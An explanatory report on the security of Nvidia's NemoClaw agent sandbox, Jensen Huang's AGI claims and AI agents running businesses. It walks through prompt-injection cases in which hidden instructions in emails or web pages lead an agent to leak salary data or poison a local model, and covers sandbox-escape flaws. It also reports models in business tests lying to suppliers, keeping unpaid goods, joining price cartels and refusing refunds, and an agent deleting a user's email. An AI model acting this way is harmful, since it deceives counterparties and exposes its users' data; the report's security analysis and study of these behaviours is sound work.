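The agent can't work without sending data to the model service, and a thief would not normally be able to see what arrives there. ClawHub and npm are more worrying because anyone can publish material there. OpenShell limits which programs can connect to them, and a thief would still need a way to collect what the agent sent. Even so, Nvidia warns in its security guide that every allowed address is "a potential data exfiltration path", meaning a way for data to leave without permission.

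Giving an agent orders through a chat app opens another path. The Telegram permission lets the agent write to any chat its bot account can reach, and the Slack permission lets it post in any channel open to the bot. A company assistant that follows OpenClaw's usual pattern, answering in Slack and working on internal files, therefore has all three abilities by design.

Huang can be read more generously in two ways. He may have used "communicate externally" to mean being able to contact anyone, which NemoClaw prevents in every tier except Personal. He also said "at any time", which might mean that an agent could have all three abilities, but never all at once. An operator could let the agent browse first, then close the network before opening the payroll file. But a hidden instruction from a web page could stay in the agent's context, or in a file it had saved, and take effect when the operator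 reopened the network.

An operator can make an agent follow the rule strictly by choosing the Restricted tier and a local model, then removing the remaining outside addresses from the policy. The agent could run code on the payroll file but couldn't send it anywhere. It also couldn't search the web, install a missing tool or take instructions by chat, so it would lose much of what made OpenClaw popular. NemoClaw leaves this choice to the operator because it sets each permission separately and none of its five layers checks the combination.

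### What can the sandbox stop?

The sandbox is most useful for preventing damage to the host machine. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to delete the owner's documents, the agent finds only the files in its container. This protection fails if the software has a flaw that lets a program escape, as it did for part of 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's record of a sandbox escape in OpenShell for Linux, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. (A CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue.) An attacker who used the flaw could run code and alter data outside the sandbox. It affected OpenShell up to version 0.0.33, far behind the version NemoClaw installed by the end of November.

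OpenShell also blocks contact with unlisted sites and can limit what an agent does on a listed one. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a Linux flaw that let requests bypass the rules on which parts of a site an agent may use. In the sales example, the policy limited curl to addresses beginning with `/orders/`. On an affected version, a misled agent might have reached other records on the same server, though the report doesn't suggest it could have contacted an unlisted server.

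The third protection replaces raw keys with placeholders. In April Nvidia disclosed a flaw in how NemoClaw created its sandboxes. According to *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, planted text could cause the agent to read the host's environment variables and send them out. These are settings that an operating system passes to its programs, and developers often keep API keys in them. An attacker could therefore have used prompt injection, which NemoClaw was supposed to contain, to take real keys from the host. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 8.6, and it affected versions before 0.0.18.

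Nvidia disclosed most of these problems on 25 August, in a bulletin that covered 18 flaws by Security NEXT's count. One was a second OpenShell flaw with a severity of 9.9, in the interface that creates sandboxes. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to install the updates and also listed flaws in the DGX Spark.

Companies that installed the early versions could not rely on Nvidia's claim that even an attacker who controls the agent can't override the policy. Nvidia released updates with the list of flaws, and a long list can be a sign that a company is looking for them.

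### What can it not stop?

Even a flawless sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. Suppose a hidden instruction in a supplier's email tells the agent to post the company's salary list in a Slack channel that includes outside contractors. If the policy lets the agent post to Slack, OpenShell forwards the message because the program and the destination are both permitted.

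Nvidia's answer is narrower rules. In its ready-made permission for GitHub, only the version-control program git can contact the main site, so a script that the agent wrote can't upload files there directly. OpenShell can also inspect requests that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its rules can name individual tools, so an operator could let the agent look up one customer in a database but block the tool that exports the whole list. Narrower rules are a real gain, but they don't help when good and bad uses of a tool involve the same kind of request, such as posting a lunch menu or posting the salary list.

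For Slack, the company could do more by giving the bot access to fewer channels, which it would set in Slack, not in NemoClaw. Huang similarly told Fridman that Nvidia would also limit agents according to the rights a company had granted and connect them to "a policy engine that all these enterprises already have". If an employee isn't allowed to see salaries, an agent with the same rights can't leak them. But many employees need confidential information for their jobs.

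Nvidia's work with security companies helps only indirectly with this problem. For example, CrowdStrike's Nemotron-based security agents may help a company notice an attack, but noticing an attack is separate from deciding what an OpenClaw agent is allowed to post.

The sandbox also can't detect when a permitted action is a mistake. Summer Yue's agent deleted email after losing the instruction to wait. If Yue had run it in NemoClaw with full permission to manage the mailbox, OpenShell would have allowed every deletion. If the policy had let it read mail but not delete or move any, the mail would have survived, because OpenShell would have kept enforcing the rule after the instruction dropped out of the agent's context. NemoClaw can prevent this kind of accident only if someone anticipates it. NVIDIA advises giving an agent read-only access wherever it only needs to read, and warns that permitting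 one type of request on GitHub would let it delete whole code repositories.

A careless operator is harder to guard against. A busy person may approve every blocked request to keep the work moving, and those approvals stay in effect after the job ends. Nvidia tells operators to review every request and, if they keep approving the same site, to write a rule that limits which programs can reach it and which pages they can access. That would reduce the number of prompts and make the remaining ones easier to take seriously.

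### The August flaw in the local model server

The best-known NemoClaw flaw of the year, CVE-2026-65105, affected people who ran their models locally through Ollama, a model server that runs outside the sandbox. To let the agent reach Ollama from inside, NemoClaw's setup opened the server to every network the machine was connected to. Ollama doesn't require a password, so other devices on those networks could use it.

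Ofek Itach and Elad Luz of Oasis Security found the problem and reported it to Nvidia before publishing. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) shows that a malicious web page could also reach the server if the owner merely visited the page. The attacker could then plant hidden instructions in the model itself that would affect every later conversation. Owners had little reason to suspect anything, because the installer had listed Ollama as running on "localhost", which normally means only the same machine can reach it.

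Nvidia made this worse by recommending Ollama for sensitive work on the grounds that the data stays on the machine. People who followed that advice were exposed, while those who used a hosted model were not. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security-testing company Black Duck explains that running a model locally doesn't make it private, because privacy depends on who can reach it.

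Nvidia rated the flaw's severity at 8.1, or "High". According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026), Nvidia based that score on information theft and service disruption, and assumed that an attacker could not alter anything. Itach and Luz regard altering the model as the most serious consequence and demonstrated it on video. Counting it in full would raise the score to 8.8 under the standard formula, still "High".

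Accounts of who was affected also differ:

- **Linux:** NVIDIA lists versions up to 0.0.25 as vulnerable. Luz told The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) that version 0.0.35 contained the fix, which leaves the status of the nine versions in between unclear.
- **Mac:** Nvidia's record doesn't mention Macs, but Luz said the researchers had tested the full attack on one. He gave 0.0.35 as the fixed version here too.
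- **Windows:** Nvidia's record doesn't mention Windows either. According to Luz, there was no fix as of 25 August, only a warning that Nvidia had added to the Windows installation in version 0.0.34.

The Hacker News checked Nvidia's instructions and code and found that the risky setting remained in one arrangement, with Ollama running directly on Windows and the agent in Docker. On Linux and Mac, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama private behind a relay that requires a token. The headline of eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) could easily have led Windows users to think the patch covered them. The safest course is to use a version later than 0.0.35 and, on Windows, to avoid the arrangement that still exposes Ollama.

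Nobody had reported an attack using the flaw when it was disclosed. According to OpenCVE, it was also not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

OpenShell continued to enforce its policy throughout, so an agent with a poisoned model still couldn't contact an unlisted site. Itach and Luz acknowledge that this is meaningful protection, but they object that a useful agent has access to code, internal systems and cloud services, and an attacker who controls its model can use all of them. Luz told SiliconANGLE that the possible damage depends on what an agent is allowed to do, not on how well it is isolated. Oasis sells software for managing that kind of access, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But the Slack example leads to the same conclusion and involves no flaw in the software.

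### What have independent tests found?

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026), published five weeks after the launch, describes an independent test of NemoClaw in which Lasso Security researched ways to get an OpenClaw agent's data out of Nvidia's sandbox. Pearl writes that a sandbox for agents should protect the host from whatever is inside, and also keep sensitive data in and attackers out. Pearl concludes from this research that putting an agent in a locked-down container doesn't neutralise attacks aimed at the AI itself. Lasso has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells AI security products, but Nvidia's own warning about permitted addresses is consistent with it.

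In the narrower August demonstration, Itach and Luz asked an agent a simple question, exposed the machine to their web page and asked the question again. The second answer contained a marker they had planted. This proves that the attack works, but one success can't show how much safer NemoClaw makes an agent. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks and hostile messages, with and without OpenShell, and count both the leaks and the tasks it finished. They would need to count finished tasks because blocking all of an agent's access would keep it safe but leave it of little use.

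Such a test would probably show that OpenShell does little to stop models from being misled, since it leaves the hostile text in the agent's context. It helps afterwards, when the agent tries to act. In the earlier example, 200 hostile messages had about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the policy blocked nine out of ten of the resulting actions, the chance of harm would fall to about 10%. That blocking rate is only illustrative, and an attacker who knew the policy would ask for something it allowed. NemoClaw should therefore protect better against mass attacks, which can't be adapted to each victim, than against someone who has studied one company.

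### Is NemoClaw ready for production?

Nvidia warned against using NemoClaw in production when it released the software in March. The software was still labeled "alpha" in October, which shows that the warning still applied. Alpha usually means an early version that may change without notice or fail in ways its makers haven't yet found. The December product page refers to industrial scale, which gives a different impression.

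The documentation from the start of December also shows unfinished work. Nvidia had not yet added Linux computers with its own N1x chip to the list of supported systems, because it hadn't finished the tests on real machines. Users still had to switch on an experimental setting before running some models locally.

New versions come out very often. NemoClaw had reached at least 0.0.18 when Nvidia disclosed the April flaw, six weeks after the launch, and OpenShell had reached 0.0.116 by the end of November. If OpenShell's numbering started near zero in March and each number was a release, a new version came out about every two days, roughly the pace that made OpenClaw hard for companies to review.

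A security department therefore has to choose between keeping one version it has studied carefully and installing each update promptly, with little time to check the code. A company that had stayed on OpenShell 0.0.33 would have been running software with a known sandbox escape by late August. Large software companies that build OpenShell into their own products can afford to test each version before passing it on to customers. A smaller company that installs NemoClaw directly has to do that testing itself, so for now it should limit the agent to information it could tolerate having leaked.

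## What did Huang mean by "we've achieved AGI"?

Almost 80 minutes after discussing NemoClaw's security with Lex Fridman, Huang told him that AGI had arrived. He was responding to Fridman's proposed definition of AGI as an AI that can start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang thought an agent might manage this for a few months with one lucky app. He did not say that AI could do everything people can do, and about two minutes later he put the odds of agents building Nvidia at zero.

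### The exchange with Fridman

The exchange begins at about 1 hour 55 minutes in the transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman first agreed with Huang, who had evidently told him before that any timeline for AGI depends on how one defines it. He then offered what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", an AI system that could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang asked whether it had to be a good company or just a company, and Fridman said it had to be worth more than a billion dollars. The AI would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, and manage a team of agents and humans. Fridman asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

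"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company. Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He imagined a claw creating a simple web service that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He said the early internet era had many such companies, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could produce now. He did not know what the app would be, but said he could not have predicted those earlier companies either.

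When Fridman warned that this would excite a lot of people, Huang said that people in China were already getting their claws to look for work and make money. He said he would not be surprised if somebody created a digital influencer or an app for feeding a virtual pet that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. But he added that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent".

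The podcast's transcript has "Claude" and "Open-Claude" in this passage, so Huang appears to be discussing Anthropic's model. These are almost certainly mistakes for "claw" and "OpenClaw". In published notes on the interview, Lockwood quotes the same sentences with "Claw" and "OpenClaw".

Some reports also misstated the claim. The blog post *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* (2026) stated that Nvidia had achieved AGI. But Fridman had asked about OpenClaw, which is not Nvidia's, so Huang's "we" meant the industry or people in general. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, attributes the billion-dollar definition to Huang, but Fridman proposed it and Huang accepted it.

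### Is a 50-cent app a billion-dollar company?

If two billion people each paid 50 cents once, the app would take in $1 billion in revenue. The company would still have to pay for computing, payment fees and tax. A company's worth is what a buyer would pay for it, which depends mainly on its future profits. If everyone knows the app is about to close, the buyer gets only the cash left in the bank, which would be less than $1 billion.

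If Huang's "a few billion" means three billion customers paying 50 cents each, the company would take in $1.5 billion and could spend a third of that and still have $1 billion in cash. But more than a third of the world's population would have to buy the app. Even ChatGPT, which people can use for free, has fewer than half that many weekly users.

An agent could reach $1 billion more easily by impressing investors, who often value fast-growing software companies at several times their annual revenue. At ten times revenue, the company would need sales of $100 million a year, or 200 million purchases at 50 cents. It might then be worth $1 billion on paper and nothing two months later. This would meet Fridman's definition, since he set no minimum time, but the valuation would partly reflect the investors' misjudgment.

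Huang's example also depends on luck. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of a hit, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, but the winner would be no more capable than the agents that failed. Human founders need luck too, so a fair test, which Huang did not provide, would compare how often agents and people succeed with the same money and time.

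Even without these problems, Fridman's test would be a poor measure of general intelligence. Almost everyone would fail it, although human ability is the usual standard for AGI. A program could also pass it by creating one successful app, yet be unable to do most other things. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, notes that few AI researchers would accept the definition, because most think of AGI as covering a vast range of human cognitive skills, some of which a founder may never need.

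### Did Huang contradict himself?

Fridman's definition had two parts, and Huang's answers to them seem to conflict. The first part was whether AI could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia, a company worth more than $4 trillion in March. If agents have zero chance of building Nvidia, they cannot do what he has done, and AI does not meet this part of the definition. Huang said "now" only to the second part, a company worth a billion dollars, which is about one four-thousandth of Nvidia's value. Fridman had treated the two parts as the same thing, which caused some of the confusion.

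Read charitably, Huang treated the definition like an engineering specification and looked for the least that would satisfy it. His question about whether the company had to be good and his remark that Fridman had not said "forever" both fit this reading. Lockwood read it this way and called it a "smart answer". Huang would then have meant that AGI, by the definition he had just heard, was possible with the agents of March 2026, which does not conflict with the zero percent.

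Even so, "achieved" was too strong a word. Huang supported it with what he called "possible" or "not out of the question", and named no company that an agent had built. Ten minutes earlier, he had told Fridman that he was "fairly certain" about most of what he says in public because it affects other people, so listeners had reason to take him at his word.

His next remarks suggest that he did not think AI could replace most workers. He told Fridman that a job's purpose differs from its tasks, and gave radiology as an example. He said AI had become better than people at reading scans, yet the number of radiologists grew because faster reading let hospitals treat more patients. He expected Nvidia to employ more software engineers for the same reason.

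Huang had made a similar point on the All-In podcast a few days earlier. According to TechSpot (2026), he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. A chief executive who believed AI could do everything an engineer does would have little reason to hire more engineers and give each a token budget. So in March, Huang seems to have meant that AI had become a powerful tool that might occasionally make a fortune with little human help.

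### What has he said about AGI at other times?

In November 2023, at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, and again in March 2024, at Stanford University, Huang said AGI was about five years away, which pointed to 2028 or 2029. Both times he meant an AI that could do well on the tests people take. When he said "now" in March 2026, he was answering a question about a company, so his reply does not show that AI had progressed faster than he forecast.

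TechSpot (2026) reports that on Nvidia's earnings call in late August 2026, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. Taken literally, the second claim is odd, because an AI that succeeds only at certain tasks is not general. He cared more that AI had begun to do productive work and that companies could sell its tokens at a profit.

Less than two weeks later, on 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched three days before. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller is the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia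 chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000.

The charitable reading of the March remark does not apply here, because nobody had offered Huang an unusual definition of AGI and he gave none of his own. He also named a particular model, made by a company in which Nvidia had invested $30 billion in February.

OpenAI was more careful than Huang. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he thought the company had reached AGI but left them to decide, and its official launch posts did not use the term. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

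Replies to Huang were divided. Jim Cramer, who had interviewed him in March, said Nvidia was benefiting from the release, and the head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes a reply in which Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

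### How did investors react?

Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the podcast in March. American markets were closed for Labor Day on the Monday after the September post, and Nvidia fell 2% on Tuesday. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15% that day, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding to Astra by buying shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI's success. He thought they sold Nvidia shares to do this because they already expected so much of the company. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year, and Luria said that "nobody believes it can continue". His explanation is plausible, but one day's prices cannot confirm it. Investors could also have responded to Astra the previous Friday, before Huang wrote anything.

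Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks share prices are the wrong place to look. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on a stock exchange. Even if their models were extraordinary, competition might also keep their profits low, as it did for the taxi apps Uber and Lyft. Halperin would look instead at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which investors can observe in US government bonds whose payments rise with prices.

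His argument starts from what people would do if they expected AGI to make them much richer. They would have less reason to save for the future, and companies would want to borrow more in order to build things. With more borrowers and fewer savers, the real interest rate would rise. Economists often write the relationship as:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If γ is about 1, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to the real interest rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. If investors believed AI executives who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be close to 10%.

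Higher real interest rates could even lower Nvidia's share price. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 today at a real rate of 2%, but only about $39 at 10%, so Nvidia's expected profits in that year would have to more than double to be worth the same today.

Real rates had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributed part of this to spending on data centres. But they were still far below 10%, and Astra barely moved them. He also pointed Roytburg to work by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases. Halperin read this as a sign that the models had disappointed investors.

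The fall has another possible explanation. Halperin himself suggested that worries about cyberattacks or human extinction could drive investors from shares into Treasuries. Heavy buying of Treasuries lowers their yields, so an alarming model could produce the same pattern as a disappointing one.

Interest rates reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and they are good evidence that few investors expected explosive growth in September 2026. But an AI could match an educated adult on every mental task and still be too expensive, or adopted too slowly, to raise growth much. Such an AI would not show up in interest rates, so they test economic definitions of AGI far better than cognitive ones.

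### Do late-2026 models meet other definitions?

According to Kahn, Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s to distinguish broadly capable AI from programs that do one thing. Neither use came with a test for whether a system is AGI, and people have since proposed many.

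Whether AI counts as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a balanced range of abilities or efficient learning, and there was too little evidence to judge it under definitions based on replacing human labour. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved enough since then to make some of these verdicts worth revisiting.

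OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking, and a language model cannot do it without a capable robot. If only computer work counts, the main obstacle is the requirement to be "highly autonomous". Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This was one errand with a model about two months older than Astra, but the errand required only persistence, not special skill.

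OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the state of the art in professional work. That means it did better than other models, which doesn't show that it does better than people at most jobs. On the evidence of late 2026, no model meets the charter's definition of AGI if physical work counts, and it is doubtful that any does even if physical work is excluded.

From 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights only to pre-AGI technology, so the two companies needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify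 any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. Brockman's and Huang's statements in September therefore had no effect under the clause.

OpenAI would have been far from the threshold anyway. It reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025, used up $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. But profit is a strange measure of intelligence, because it also depends on prices and competitors. If two companies each built AGI and undercut each other's prices, perhaps neither would ever earn $100 billion.

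*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposes that an AGI should "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides these abilities into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, using an extensively tested psychological theory of human intelligence. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

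GPT-5 received no points for storing long-term memories, so it could not have scored above 90% even with full marks in everything else. A simple average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero because of its zero for memory storage. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI in any practical sense.

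The project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and no official score for Astra or its rivals appears to have been published since. These newer models would probably do better than GPT-5, but some of their most impressive progress would add little to their scores. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but mathematics is worth at most 10 points. Long-term memory is still the most likely reason a late-2026 model would fall short.

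**DeepMind's ten faculties.** A week before the podcast came out, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, proposed a stricter scheme. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would compare an AI with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Kahn reports that an AGI would have to match the median adult in all ten, so strong reasoning could not make up for poor memory.

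Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests measured worst. Nobody appears to have published a full profile of a late-2026 model, so it is unclear how many of the ten faculties Astra would pass. But one clear failure would disqualify it, and the most likely failures are in learning and memory.

**Learning new skills.** Late-2026 models do best on a test from ARC Prize, a foundation that defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives an AI unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to work out the goal and rules by playing. The foundation also tested about 500 members of the public. GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% in July 2026.

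According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. At its highest reasoning setting in the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient in this way.

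Other companies soon caught up. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95% score for the original GPT-6 is much closer to the result from the more generous harness.

This is the best evidence for Huang's September claim, but he did not mention it. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can build on a game it learned days earlier, as a person can.

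### Who thinks AGI has arrived?

Before Huang made his claim, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Noema* in October 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI. Their main reason was that one model could handle many subjects, languages and kinds of task, including some that its makers had not planned for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. They thought a general intelligence could have serious weaknesses, as people do.

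Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, disagreed. Todd accepted that AI was impressively general and superhuman at some tasks, but denied that it was AGI because it was still worse than almost all humans at others. His essay and the *Noema* article mostly agree about what the models can do, but disagree about whether "general" means able to do many things or able to do everything an ordinary person can.

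Analysts at the research firm Forrester took the first side after Astra's release. In August 2025 they had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. They judged that Astra just met their first stage, citing the small software libraries it wrote for itself while playing the ARC games. They conceded that its learning "dies with the run" and that it cannot build up shared context over months as a colleague does.

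Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance. But its definition of AGI includes autonomy across domains, while its first stage requires an AI to be effective only in a specific domain and under close supervision. Such an AI is a useful assistant, and calling it AGI ignores most of what "general" means.

Marcus is at the other extreme. He helped write the ten-domain definition, and he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a more concrete set of ten challenges. These include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several of the challenges describe superintelligence. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which very few educated adults could write, but not for laughing at the right moments. Judging by its results on the ARC games, Astra might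 soon pass the video-game challenge, if it hasn't already.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In October 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he expected AGI in two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five.

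Legg avoids some of the argument by using two thresholds. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI could do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later.

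## Can an AI agent start and run a billion-dollar company?

Nobody had documented an AI agent starting and running a billion-dollar company by December 2026. Agents could handle most of the separate tasks in a small shop, and the best one matched human professionals on about four in ten freelance projects. But a shop and a café that agents ran with real staff and premises were still losing money in September. The best argument for Huang's claim is that if attempts are cheap enough, one of a great many might succeed by luck.

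Fridman divided the job into innovating, finding customers, selling to them, and building and managing a team of agents and humans. He didn't mention that the law and banks also require a person to sign for a company, own it and answer for what it does. Researchers have tested selling more than the other parts of the job.

### Selling from a vending machine

The best-known early trial began in 2025, when Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the set-up, which Anthropic built with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

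Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its employees regularly stepped in to help.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database and a web browser, and let it always see what each item had cost. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research an item's price and delivery time before quoting either. The quoted prices were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

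Claudius remained easy to cheat. Anthropic lent it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Reporters had manipulated it into giving away its inventory. Anthropic suspected that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would.

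These results are now outdated. By the end of 2025, the best models could run an office vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement.

### A simulated year in business

Testing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. The simulator calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

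The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model has to stay consistent for much longer than in an ordinary task.

The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. They predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

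| Model | Average final balance | Model fees for the year | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not stated | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing with other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not stated | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
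| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, which beat its main rivals early in 2026, finished with about $8,000, about half of Astra's balance. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with, but Grok 4.7 made about $10,000.

Some of the profits came from lies that a real supplier might check or sue over. In one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, multiplied them by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score evidently did not require dishonesty.

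*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary, gives a human baseline of $63,000, about four times the best model's $15,515. The baseline deserves caution, but it suggests that even the best model could have made much more money.

Astra made about $14,200 in its year, after subtracting the starting money and model fees. If investors valued a vending company at ten times its annual profit, a $1 billion company would need to make $100 million a year, which would take about 7,000 machines as profitable as Astra's. Someone would have to find 7,000 good sites and hire people to refill the machines. Vending-Bench doesn't test either task, because the model starts with a site and customers who already walk past it.

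### Finding customers for a real shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by AI agents. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted that it would make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

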